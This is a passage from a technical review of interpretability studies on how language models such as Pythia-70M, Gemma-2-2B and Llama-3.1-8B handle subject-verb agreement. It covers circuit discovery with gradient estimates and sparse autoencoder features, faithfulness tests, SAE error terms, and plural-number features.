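Agreement was the least sensitive of the three tasks. The values for the names task were low partly because its circuits had only 3 to 12 connections, so a single change had a large effect on the index. The agreement circuits were small too, with 16 to 25 connections, and their outputs differed from the full model's on about three quarters of the prompts. Circuits that reproduce the model so poorly may not show how stable larger, more faithful ones would be.

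Later reports are more favourable. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software package for finding circuits, reports that gradient methods give highly stable circuits when the data is resampled, and recommends EAP-IG as the default. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) accepts that EAP-IG circuits change under resampling, but describes a related method, CEAP, whose circuits were at least as stable in four GPT-2 and Pythia models, on tasks that included agreement. The greater stability did not make the circuits less faithful. The paper also found that different sentence templates activate different circuits, and advises searching for each circuit separately. Some of the apparent instability may therefore come from changes in the mix of templates between samples. It remains uncertain how unstable the circuits are, and this probably depends on the task, the size of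 the circuit and the method.

### When to run the exact patches

Any claim about a particular component needs an exact patch, which takes little compute if only the high-scoring components are patched. Testing 100 features on 50 pairs of prompts, for example, takes 5,000 forward passes. Kramár and colleagues and Nanda both recommend using the estimates as a filter in this way. Researchers can use the exact patches to identify components that scored too high, but they will still miss important ones that scored too low to be selected.

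Components where the estimates are known to be unreliable need exact patches, whatever their estimated scores. In a study of subject-verb agreement, these are the first MLP layer and the residual stream in early layers. Whole layers and residual stream vectors are few enough to patch exactly from the start. A low estimate isn't enough evidence for a claim that a feature does not affect the verb, because a flat region of the metric or two routes with cancelling effects can also produce a low score.

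Kramár and colleagues propose a statistical check for all the remaining components. They patch random subsets of these components. For each component, they compare the average effect of patching subsets that include it with the average for subsets that don't. They use the differences and their spread to calculate an upper limit on the largest effect the search could have missed. The calculation assumes that the effects of components in a subset roughly add up, so it is less reliable where components interact strongly.

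A circuit needs to be tested as a whole by actually ablating everything outside it, since the agreement circuit without its connection to the first MLP layer seemed good until it was tested this way. Exact patches don't solve the sampling problem, because exact effects also vary between prompts. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8. At that threshold, two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their connections on average.

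## Sparse features behind verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

Gradient estimates let a researcher score every feature of a sparse autoencoder at once. Marks and colleagues used these estimates to look for the features behind verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B (a Google model with 26 layers). They wanted a set of features small enough for a person to read every one, and hoped to work out from it how each model chooses the verb.

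For Pythia-70M, they used the 19 SAEs they had trained. For Gemma-2-2B, they used SAEs from Google's public Gemma Scope collection, one each for the attention, MLP and residual stream of every layer. That makes 78 SAEs with 16,384 features each, or about 1.3 million features per token.

### Making the features part of the computation

An SAE only reads the model's activations, so changing the strength of a feature does nothing to the model by itself. During the run, Marks and colleagues therefore replace each activation x with the sum into which the SAE divides it:

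x → f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Because the sum includes the error, the model's output stays the same. But the later layers now receive a vector that depends on the strength of each feature, so a researcher can patch one feature at a time.

Suppose x has only two coordinates. At "teacher" it is (2.0, 1.1), the SAE reconstructs it as (1.8, 1.0), and the error is (0.2, 0.1). The "plural noun" feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 0. Patching the strength to 3 adds (1.8, 2.4), so the later layers receive (3.8, 3.5). If the researcher had dropped the error, the later layers would have received (3.6, 3.4), and the result would have mixed the effect of the patch with that of the reconstruction error.

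The gradients need care for the same reason. Software would normally compute the error as x minus the reconstruction. Raising a feature's strength by 1 would then add the feature's direction to the reconstruction and subtract it from the error, so their sum wouldn't change and every feature would get a gradient of zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the error as a constant when computing feature gradients. They also pass the gradient for x back to the earlier layers unchanged, so that inserting an SAE doesn't distort the scores of earlier components.

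Each error is a separate component, and patching it replaces the whole error vector at one position. In Pythia-70M, an error node covers 512 numbers and a feature node covers only one. This makes it hard to compare the sizes of circuits with and without error nodes.

### Averages and thresholds

Every feature and every error, at every token position, is a candidate for the circuit. Marks and colleagues estimate its effect on each pair of prompts with integrated gradients, average over the pairs, and keep it if

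|average estimated IE| > threshold

The threshold determines the size of the circuit. The tests of how well circuits of different sizes work used many thresholds. The circuits labelled by hand used thresholds between 0.073 and 0.5, chosen to leave a manageable number of nodes. Since the metric is a difference of logarithms, a node passes a threshold of 0.1 if patching it changes the odds between the two verbs by about 10% or more.

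Taking the absolute value also keeps nodes with negative effects, which consistently push the model toward the wrong verb. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* reports that some of the neurons that act on the verb in Pythia-1B also oppose agreement.

A threshold can also discard a large effect that is spread across many nodes. Fifty nodes with an effect of 0.08 each would all fall below a threshold of 0.1. If their effects add up, together they would move the metric by 4.0, nearly the whole gap of 4.4 between "The teacher" and "The teachers".

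### Scoring a connection between two features

To find out which features influence which others, Marks and colleagues also score connections, or edges. The score of an edge from an earlier node u to a later node d answers a hypothetical question. Suppose u took its patch value, every node between u and d kept its clean value, and d changed accordingly. How far would the metric move if d took this new value in an otherwise clean run? The gradient estimate is

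edge score = (gradient of m for d) × (direct gradient of d for u) × (patch value of u − clean value of u)

The direct gradient treats all the nodes in between as constants, so it leaves out any influence that passes through them.

As an example with invented numbers, let u be the "plural noun" feature after layer 3, which rises from 0 to 3. Let d be a feature after layer 4 that promotes plural verbs, and let w be a feature in the output of layer 4's MLP, which lies between the two. Each unit of u raises d by 0.2 directly and raises w by 0.5. Each unit of w raises d by 0.4, and each unit of d raises the metric by 1.0.

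| Edge | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| u to d | 1.0 × 0.2 × 3 | 0.6 |
| u to w | 0.4 × 0.5 × 3 | 0.6 |
| w to d | 1.0 × 0.4 × 1.5 | 0.6 |

The two edges that leave u add up to 1.2, the same as the earlier gradient estimate for patching the plural feature. Half of this effect goes directly to the verb feature and half goes through the MLP. The third edge is the second step of the route through w, so adding it would count that route twice.

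If d is an error, which is a vector, Marks and colleagues first multiply it by the gradient of the metric. This gives a single number, so they need only two backward passes instead of one for each coordinate. For the labelled agreement circuits, they set the threshold for keeping edges at about a tenth of the threshold for nodes.

Their main tests of a circuit ablate only nodes, not edges, so they don't show whether the edge scores are right. Arora and colleagues did test edges, using MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They took the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores, which have up to 500,000 possible connections per prompt, and removed the lowest-scoring connections. Keeping about 100,000 was enough for a faithfulness above 80%. Scores that excluded routes through intermediate MLP layers selected better connections than scores that included them, which supports counting only direct influence.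 But a reader would learn little from a diagram with 100,000 arrows, even if it had few nodes.

### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit C, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to that node's average over the agreement prompts, at the same token position. They then average the metric over pairs of prompts that they hadn't used to find the circuit. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains:

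faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every node ablated. Completeness is the same ratio for the rest of the model, after ablating the circuit itself:

completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because a lower score means a more complete circuit.

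In the teacher example, the clean metric is −2.0 for "The teacher" and, with the verbs swapped, −2.4 for "The teachers", so m(M), the average, is −2.2. With every node set to its average value, the model gives the same output for both prompts. If that output favours "are" by 0.2, the metric is +0.2 for the first prompt and −0.2 for the second, so m(∅) is 0. A circuit whose metric averages −1.76 has a faithfulness of 0.8. If ablating that circuit leaves an average of −0.11, its completeness is 0.05.

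The table gives the main results, averaged over the four sentence structures.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in a feature circuit that keeps most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons in a circuit that keeps half of the performance | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Feature nodes to ablate to eliminate the performance | a few | a few |
| Neurons to ablate for the same effect | hundreds | thousands |

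Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used relevance patching on three of the structures in Pythia-70M and got the same counts, about 100 features and 1,500 neurons. The result therefore doesn't depend on integrated gradients, although both studies used the same SAEs.

The test ablates nodes only in the last two thirds of the network, which in Pythia-70M means the last four layers, and leaves the earlier layers intact. Marks and colleagues found that nodes in the early layers mostly respond to particular words, and the test sentences contain different words from the sentences used to find the circuit, so an early node for "teacher" would not help with "athlete". The figure of 100 nodes therefore covers how the model uses a subject's number once the early layers have processed the noun, but not how it recognises "teachers" as plural. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, which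 studies Pythia-1B, similarly leaves out the first MLP layer at the subject, because ablating it there damages the model in general.

The comparison with neurons, where "neuron" means any coordinate of an activation vector, is less favourable to features than the table suggests. In Gemma-2-2B, as in Llama, Arora and colleagues got circuits about 100 times smaller when they replaced the coordinates of MLP outputs with the neurons inside MLP layers. Features kept a small advantage over these MLP neurons when both were scored with integrated gradients, but in Llama the advantage disappeared with relevance patching. Using SAEs with 65,000 features instead of 16,000 made little difference to circuit size.

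Arora and colleagues also examined why the two kinds of neuron differ so much. The scores of MLP neurons have more extreme values, so a few neurons account for more of the effect. The important MLP neurons occur throughout the model's depth, while the important coordinates of MLP outputs are nearly all in the last two layers.

Circuits of neurons can be even smaller. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* found that a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head did nearly as well as a set with about 6,000 times as many MLP neurons. The circuit traces one route by which grammatical number gets from the subject to the verb. The paper doesn't present it as the complete mechanism, since another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number.

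Faithfulness compares averages, so errors on individual prompts can cancel out. In the teacher example, a circuit that gave −3.4 for one prompt and −1.0 for the other would average −2.2 and have a perfect faithfulness of 1, despite being off by 1.4 on each prompt.

### The circuit for a relative clause

Marks and colleagues closely examined one structure, agreement across a relative clause. In a typical pair, "The girl that the teacher sees" takes "has" and "The girls that the teacher sees" takes "have". They labeled each feature in the circuit by reading the passages on which it was active, then grouped the labels.

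| Group | Where the features are active | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Number detectors | The subject, "girl" or "girls" | Register whether the subject is singular or plural |
| Clause-boundary detectors | "that" and the end of the clause | Bring the subject's number to the last word |
| Number trackers (Gemma only) | Every word of the subject's noun phrase | Keep the number available until the phrase ends |
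| Verb-form features | The subject and the last word | Promote singular or plural verbs |

In both models, the subject's number affects the verb form in two ways. First, the number detectors activate features that promote the matching verb form wherever a verb might follow. Second, attention copies information about the number to the last word of the clause, aided by the boundary detectors, and features there promote the right verb.

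Gemma-2-2B has an additional group of features that track number. One of them, in the residual stream at layer 12, is active throughout a noun phrase whose main noun is plural, except on a singular distractor phrase inside it. In "The girls that the teacher sees", such a feature would be active on "girls", "that" and "sees", but not on "the teacher". This fits the earlier findings in BERT and Gemma 2B that the words between subject and verb also carry the subject's number.

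The label "clause-boundary detector" is slightly misleading, because the boundary detectors in the circuit must also vary in strength with the subject's number. Both prompts contain the same relative clause, so a feature that responded to "that" in the same way after "girl" and "girls" would score exactly zero and be left out of the circuit. Features that respond only to the presence of a relative clause may be just as necessary for choosing the verb, but finding them would take pairs in which only one prompt contains a relative clause.

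The two routes describe the strongest effects, but unlabelled nodes account for most of the performance. To keep the labelling manageable, Marks and colleagues used circuits of only 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B. Each has a faithfulness of 0.21, even though the test leaves the early layers intact. In the teacher example, that would reduce the average preference for the right verb from 2.2 to 0.46, making it only 1.6 times as probable as the wrong one instead of 9 times.

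The claim that 100 nodes keep most of the performance shouldn't be applied to the labeled circuit, which has 86 nodes but a faithfulness of 0.21. The claim is an average over four structures, two of which have the subject next to the verb and are probably easier to cover with a small circuit. Some of the 86 nodes are also in the early layers, where they can't raise the score because the test doesn't change those layers.

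Some nodes in the labelled circuits are error terms, which have no passages to read. Marks and colleagues inferred each error term's role from its position in the circuit, and left it out of the groups when its role was unclear.

### One mechanism for two kinds of phrase

In both models, the circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars") share over 85% of their features. Many of the boundary detectors respond to both prepositions and relative pronouns. Marks and colleagues conclude that the models process the two structures in mostly the same way, although the grammar differs.

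This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the neuron overlaps in GPT-2, because the shared features have labels that make sense for both structures. The exact percentage, however, depends on the threshold, the minimum effect a node needs to enter a circuit. In Pythia-70M the threshold was the same for both circuits, but in Gemma-2-2B it was 0.5 for prepositional phrases and only 0.073 for relative clauses. The prepositional-phrase circuit in Gemma-2-2B therefore contains only very strong nodes, which are the most likely to matter in both structures.

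When the subject is next to the verb, the circuits are simpler. Number detectors in the early layers feed directly into features that promote a verb form, with no boundary detectors in between. Many of these features also appear in the two longer circuits, so all four structures share at least part of the last stage and differ mainly in how the subject's number gets to the last word. The Pythia-70M features that promote a verb form in simple sentences are active on anything that predicts that form, not just on subject nouns.

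### How readable the features are

One argument for using features instead of neurons is that people can understand features more easily. Marks and colleagues tested this for Pythia-70M with raters from an online group of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. For each feature or neuron, the raters saw the tokens on which it was most active, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers ablated it, and several example passages. The raters described each feature or neuron and scored its interpretability from 0 to 100.

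| Selection | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| The 30 with the largest effects on agreement across a relative clause | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| The 30 with the largest effects on a classifier of biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Selecting for effect on agreement raised the features' score by about 10 points but didn't raise the neurons' score. The raters often described features by topic ("text about politics") and overlooked grammar ("plural nouns"), which may have lowered the scores of the agreement features. Raters with this background are also better at the task than most people. "Neurons" again means the coordinates of any activation vector, so the ratings provide little evidence about the neurons inside MLP layers.

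Arora and colleagues examined 500 of those neurons for agreement across a prepositional phrase in Llama 3.1 8B. Middle-layer neurons at the subject and the preposition generally encoded the subject's number, and neurons in the last layers at the final noun encoded the verb's number. This broadly resembles the feature circuits, but single neurons were often harder to describe than features. The neuron with the largest effect at the final noun is active in one direction on the English pronoun "it" and in the other on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Automatic descriptions were also unreliable. They found that one neuron is positive on plural nouns in several languages, but its automatic description mentions "qualities or categories" for positive values and a plural suffix for negative ones.

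The biographies in the last row of the table come from a practical test. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses. They judged 55 of the 67 features in its circuit irrelevant to profession, such as those for female-associated words, and ablated them. In Pythia-70M, this raised the classifier's accuracy at identifying professions from 62% to 88.5% on data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Retraining the classifier's final layer raised accuracy to 93%.

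### What the SAE errors contribute

The feature circuits include error nodes, and the main results depend on them. Marks and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test after removing error nodes from the circuits, which sets them to their average values, like any other node outside the circuit. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage. Removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted both models and limited a circuit's performance, however many features it contained. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found the same in Pythia-70M.

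The model's architecture explains much of the difference. The residual stream is a sum, and the SAE error for an attention or MLP output affects only one of its terms, so the other terms still reach later layers. The SAE error for the residual stream contains everything the SAE misses about the whole vector at that position. If a researcher removes this error at every layer, the missing information has no other route through the model.

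Measurements on ordinary text support the same conclusion. Marks and colleagues replaced one activation at a time with its SAE reconstruction and measured how much this raised Pythia-70M's loss (the average negative log probability of the actual next token).

| Reconstructed activation | Rise in loss, depending on the layer |
|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| MLP output | 0.06 to 0.15 |
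| Residual stream | 0.24 to 0.58 |

A rise of 0.58 means that the typical probability of the right token falls by 44%. This drop comes from removing the error in just one layer, on text that wasn't chosen to test agreement. The agreement circuits may therefore collapse without the errors because the model works badly on reconstructed activations in general, rather than because the errors carry the subject's number.

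The errors are not enough by themselves either. Ablating a few features eliminated the preference for the right verb even when Marks and colleagues left every error in place. This resembles the AND case, in which the behaviour needs both parts. It also means a circuit without errors can't replace the model, although its features are clearly involved. In an earlier version of the paper, Marks and colleagues note that error nodes accounted for less of the total effect in circuits from better SAEs, and suggest using this share to measure the quality of an SAE.

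If the errors were random noise, one could hope to ignore them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what they contain in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For Gemma they used SAEs from the same collection as Marks and colleagues. They fitted a linear function that predicts the error vector from the activation x:

error = Bx + remainder

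Here B is a matrix fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on another 97,000. The linear part Bx accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and typically about half.

A feature missing from an SAE would produce such a linear part in its error. Suppose the SAE has no direction for plural nouns. The error on "teachers" then contains 3 times the plural direction, while the error on "teacher" doesn't contain it. A linear function can recover this part of the error from x because the plural direction is also in x. An error node at the subject could then encode whether the noun is singular or plural, as a feature would, and patching the error would change the verb. Engels and colleagues didn't study agreement, so it is an open question whether this happens in the circuits of Marks and colleagues.

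The remainder is harder to explain as missing features. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, and the one trained on the remainder reconstructed its data less well and had features that were harder to interpret. The remainder still affects the model's output, because each part raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2 (2024)* gives further evidence that SAE errors aren't plain noise. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities significantly more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. The gap was generally smaller for directions that resemble the natural variation between activations, and it nearly vanished in one such comparison in layer 6. An SAE error thus seems to disturb the model about as much as an equally large difference between the activations for two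 real inputs, although this varied with the layer.

Larger SAEs would probably solve only part of the problem. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, Engels and colleagues found that the linear part of the error shrank as the number of features grew, but the remainder stayed about the same size among SAEs with the same number of active features per token. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Choosing the feature strengths with a slower search instead of the SAE's encoder reduced the remainder only slightly. Adding a linear prediction from the outputs of SAEs in earlier parts of the model reduced it more, so some of what an SAE misses at one layer can be predicted from the features of earlier layers.

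## Plural features in three models, patched at full size

Marks and colleagues selected features with gradient estimates and scored each prompt on a single pair of verbs. Solinsky and Pakhomov began with similar methods but came to distrust both steps. They instead patched one feature at a time, setting it to its full strength on the other prompt, and measured the effect on 367 verbs.

They used three of the sentence structures from Marks and colleagues, which test agreement across a prepositional phrase, across a relative clause and within a relative clause. They added 200 pairs with longer relative clauses, which they wrote with ChatGPT and edited by hand. For Pythia-70M, they trained SAEs on the output of every attention and MLP layer and on the embedding and unembedding matrices. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they trained SAEs only on the embeddings, so they compared the three models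 only on the number information in a noun's embedding, before any layer has changed it.

In their notation, 0:mlp:134 is feature 134 in the output of the first MLP layer, because layer numbers start at 0. The prefixes "we" and "wu" stand for the embedding and unembedding matrices.

### Why "is" and "are" are not enough

"Is" and "are" also form the present progressive ("is walking"), and "has" and "have" form the perfect ("has walked"). Solinsky and Pakhomov object that a metric built on one of these pairs also picks up features that select a tense. The difference between the two verbs' logits cancels a feature's effect only if the feature raises both equally. If a progressive feature raises the logit of "are" by 1.0 and that of "is" by 0.6, the metric rises by 0.4, even though the feature is unrelated to the subject's number.

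This is a problem mainly when a researcher ablates a feature or forces it on. In a patch between paired prompts, a tense feature gets a score only if its strength differs between the singular and the plural prompt. Solinsky and Pakhomov present the objection as a lesson from early experiments, not as a measured result.

An older form of the objection concerns tests of a model's grammar without patching. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) imagine a model that, after "The keys to the cabinet", prefers "are" to "is" but also "exists" to "exist". It would score 100% on a test of "be" alone and 50% on a test that counts both verbs equally. They then tested real models on roughly 1,000 verbs each. When a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, GPT-2 XL scored 96% on the few verbs that earlier researchers had chosen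 by hand, but 76% on the large set. Models were generally better at verbs to which they assigned higher probability, so results for "is" and "are" may overstate how well a model handles verbs in general.

### A score over 367 verb pairs

Solinsky and Pakhomov kept only verbs whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens. They also dropped words that are often nouns, because "houses" after "The city" could be a singular verb or a plural noun. Their score for a prompt is

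score = non-verb penalty × sum over verbs of (log ratio × weight × pair penalty)

log ratio = log P(singular form) − log P(plural form)

weight = −1 / log(P(singular form) + P(plural form))

The log ratio uses the probabilities after the patch, and the weight uses those before it. A positive score means a preference for singular verbs, so the sign convention is the opposite of the one for the earlier metric m.

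The weight reduces the influence of improbable verbs, on which the model often makes mistakes. After "The dogs that the cat sees", for example, Pythia-70M gives "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and "shoot" only 0.00005. The weight also keeps common verbs from dominating the score. If the two forms of "be" have a combined probability of 10%, their weight is 0.43, while a verb with a combined probability of 0.01% has a weight of 0.11, so "be" counts only about four times as much despite being 1,000 times as probable. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also scores agreement on a large pool of about 1,100 verb pairs, but it adds up their probabilities, so a few common verbs can dominate the total.

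The two penalties are factors that equal 1 when a patch changes only the verb's form. The pair penalty falls below 1 if the patch changes a verb's overall probability, and the non-verb penalty falls below 1 if the patch changes the total probability of other words.

Because the score is multiplied by a penalty, however, a patch can seem to change grammatical number when it has only disturbed the output, as in Nanda's warning about damaged models. Suppose the score is −2.0 on the plural prompt and +2.0 on the singular one. A patch that leaves every log ratio unchanged but has a combined penalty of 0.5 moves the plural prompt's score to −1.0, a quarter of the way to the singular prompt's. Penalties alone can't move the score past zero, so they can't account for strengths well above one half when the two prompts have scores of similar size.

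### The share of the gap that one feature closes

To measure a feature's effect, Solinsky and Pakhomov divide the change in the score by the gap between the two prompts. For a patch that gives the plural prompt the feature's singular value,

strength = (patched score − plural score) / (singular score − plural score)

For the opposite patch, the singular and plural scores swap positions in the ratio. The ratio is the normalised effect from the teacher example with a different score, and *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* calls it "sufficiency".

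Take invented scores of −1.5 for "The teachers that the pilot likes" and +2.5 for the version with "teacher", a gap of 4.0. Setting a plural feature at "teachers" to its value at "teacher" raises the score to +0.74:

strength of removing the feature = (0.74 + 1.5) / 4.0 = 0.56

Setting the feature at "teacher" to its value at "teachers" lowers the score from +2.5 to +1.46:

strength of adding the feature = (1.46 − 2.5) / (−1.5 − 2.5) = 0.26

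With these scores, removing the feature makes the model prefer singular verbs after a plural noun, but the model still prefers singular verbs when the feature is added. Solinsky and Pakhomov measured the two strengths across a relative clause for we:533, the main number feature in Gemma-2-2B.

The strength is calculated for each sentence pair and then averaged, so a few pairs with a small gap can have a large influence on the result. This may matter most for sentences with a strong distractor.

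### Plural nouns carry a marker, singular nouns mostly don't

The table shows the strongest embedding feature in each model. The first number in each cell is the strength of removing the feature from a plural noun, and the second is the strength of adding it to a singular noun.

| Model and feature | Across a relative clause | Across a prepositional phrase | Within a relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
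| Pythia-70M, we:97 | 0.64, 0.21 | 0.63, 0.26 | 0.74, 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, we:533 | 0.56, 0.26 | 0.47, 0.25 | 1.10, 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, we:440 | 0.46, 0.69 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.88, 0.96 |

On these three structures, every embedding feature that passed the 0.2 threshold, except we:5548 in Llama, was high on plural nouns and low on singular ones. Some singular features also appeared in Pythia-70M on the longer relative clauses. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark number privatively, which in linguistics means that one value has a marker and the other is indicated by the marker's absence.

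Some of this pattern could come from the SAE rather than the model. Training discourages negative feature strengths, although they still occur fairly often. The SAE also adds the same offset to every reconstruction. If that offset already contains what singular nouns have in common, only plural nouns need their own feature, even if the model treats singular and plural alike.

Evidence from neurons doesn't have this weakness. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* describes a circuit in Pythia-1B whose neurons at the subject are highly active on plural nouns, and about as active on singular nouns as on words that aren't nouns. Early in training, before the models had learned agreement, they gave singular verbs a higher probability than plural verbs after every subject.

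An LSTM, an older type of network, shows a similar default towards singular verbs. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, split an LSTM's predictions into the contributions of the subject and of constant terms in the network. In simple sentences, the constant terms alone favoured the right verb after 97% of singular subjects but only 33% of plural ones. The subject's contribution alone favoured the right verb after 73% of singular subjects and all plural ones. The default doesn't simply follow frequency, because the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in the training text as the singular forms.

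GPT-2 Medium may be an exception, since Finlayson and colleagues suspected that it defaults to the plural form. They tested verbs such as "confuse", whose plural form is also the infinitive, and this may have made that form more probable for reasons unrelated to number.

### Why removing a feature can do more than adding it

The difference between removing and adding features is a separate finding that depends on how the features combine. Eight embedding features in Pythia-70M passed the threshold for agreement across a relative clause. Their strengths add up to 3.60 for removal and 0.79 for addition. If the features acted independently and in proportion to their strength, removing all eight would move the score 3.6 times as far as changing the noun.

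This resembles the AND case, where removing one feature has a large effect and adding one has little. Overlap between the directions of the eight features may also contribute, but it should raise both totals. In Llama, the two features that passed the threshold have totals of 0.67 and 0.84, closer to what we would expect if the contributions simply add up. The larger effect of removal in Pythia and Gemma need not come from the privative marking, since Llama marks the plural too, and there adding the main feature does more than removing it.

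The larger models had fewer number features, and in each of these models one feature dominated on all three structures. Solinsky and Pakhomov take this as a hopeful sign for applying the method to still larger models. However, the three models come from different families, so differences in their tokenizers, training data or SAEs could also explain the result.

Several of Pythia's features favour particular kinds of noun. The words that most strongly activate we:1173 mainly name physical objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", while those for we:365 tend to concern art, learning and religion, such as "poems", "scholars" and "churches". The mixture of features that a plural noun activates could therefore depend on its meaning, and the average strengths depend on which nouns the templates contain.

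### Features that the gradients missed

Before patching at full size, Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for number features among the 60 features with the strongest gradients. For subjects followed by a prepositional phrase, they found three plural features in the output of the first MLP layer: 0:mlp:47, 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829. For subjects inside a relative clause, such as "dog" in "The man that the dog", they found only 0:mlp:134. But when they patched the other two at full size, both also had a strong effect for subjects inside a relative clause.

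Gradients also missed important embedding features in the two larger models, especially for agreement within a relative clause. The researchers therefore patched all 16,384 embedding features in Gemma and all 32,768 in Llama, and found additional number features. They found nothing new when they did the same in Pythia-70M. They suspect that gradients shrink on the way back to the early layers of larger models.

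These failures are weaker evidence against attribution patching than they may seem. Solinsky and Pakhomov describe a filter that ranks candidate features by gradient alone, while attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the change in the feature's strength. A feature with a gradient of 0.1 whose strength changes by 10 has an estimated effect of 1.0. The filter would rank it below a feature with a gradient of 0.5 whose strength changes by 1, even though that feature's estimated effect is only 0.5. Some of the missed features might have passed a filter that included the change in strength. Curved responses, the usual reason gradient estimates fail, could account for others.

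### A feature that works when forced but is not normally used

Feature 4:mlp:961 looked like a good candidate for the feature that selects plural verbs. When Solinsky and Pakhomov switched it on at the last word of sentences such as "The man that the dog sees", it strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs across many sentences and verbs.

They then recorded the feature's strength on the same sentences without intervention. It followed the number of "dog", the noun inside the relative clause, instead of "man", the subject of the next verb. Pythia-70M therefore doesn't use this feature to choose that verb, although the later layers respond when a researcher switches it on.

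An ordinary patch between paired prompts would have avoided the mistake. "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees" contain the same inner noun, "dog", so 4:mlp:961 should have about the same strength in both, and swapping its values should change almost nothing. The problem arises when the researcher picks the value instead of copying it from the other prompt, as Solinsky and Pakhomov did in one illustration when they set this feature to 50 at the word "organization".

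Their remedy is to check that a feature's natural values fall into two separate ranges, one for singular and one for plural subjects. They measure the separation with Cliff's delta:

delta = P(value on a plural prompt is higher) − P(value on a singular prompt is higher)

Each probability is for a comparison between a random plural prompt and a random singular prompt. A feature that is higher on the plural prompt in 90% of comparisons and lower in 10% has a delta of 0.8. Solinsky and Pakhomov examined features further only if delta was above 0.7 or below −0.7. Separation alone is only a correlation, so a feature also had to change the verb when they swapped its natural values.

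What activates a feature often differs from what the feature does. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and listed the tokens that each feature's direction favours in the unembedding. An input score measured how often the feature was most active on those tokens, and an output score measured whether amplifying the feature made them more probable. Few features scored high on both. High input scores occurred mostly in early layers, and high output scores mostly in late ones.

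One feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary", but amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. The mismatch in 4:mlp:961 is harder to notice, because both its natural activity and its effect concern grammatical number. Its label would look right unless someone checked which noun the feature follows.

### One hop, two hops and distractor errors

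To trace how number reaches the verb in Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov replaced the verb score in the strength formula with the value of a later feature. Across a relative clause, for example, they set the plural feature 0:mlp:134 at the subject to its value in the singular sentence. At the last word, this moved 5:attn:966, which promotes plural verbs, 75% of the way to its own singular value. When the first feature also acted on the later one through intermediate features, they held the intermediate features at their normal values and repeated the patch. If the strength then fell below 0.2, they removed the direct connection from the diagram.

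They found two routes when other words separate the subject from the verb.

- In the one-hop route, an attention head at the last word copies number information directly from the subject.
- In the two-hop route, the information first moves to the word right after the subject, such as "that", and from there to the last word.

The two-hop route depends on two suppression steps. Feature 2:attn:1119, which is high after singular subjects, suppresses 4:attn:429, a feature that promotes plural verbs. A plural subject suppresses 2:attn:1119, which removes the suppression of 4:attn:429. Another feature, 2:attn:4007, is high after plural subjects and promotes 4:attn:429 directly. Even in the longer relative clauses, every important feature was at the subject, the word after it or the last word.

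Pythia-1B appears to have a similar pair of routes. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* reports a strength of 0.38 for patching only what the model's main head reads at the subject, and 0.18 for patching only what it reads at the preposition. Early in training, the heads that mattered read almost only from the subject.

In Pythia-70M, most of the influence on the verb goes through wu:3016, an unembedding feature. It promotes singular verbs by default, and plural subjects suppress it. Features that promote plural verbs have less effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov didn't investigate what activates wu:3016, because that would require prompts that don't lead up to a verb.

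The two-hop route also explains many distractor errors. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", which is the last word, so no attention head has to fetch the number. But the model copies the feature 4:attn:429 to every word of a relative clause that follows a plural noun, because the verb after the clause must agree with that noun. At "minister", this feature pushes the model toward a plural verb. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed it there, the preference for singular verbs rose and much of the distraction disappeared.

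"The lawyer that the ministers" causes fewer errors, probably because the route promotes plural verbs more effectively than singular ones. In GPT-2 Medium, by contrast, Finlayson and colleagues found that a plural distractor before a singular subject did the most harm.

### A random control for the query and key features

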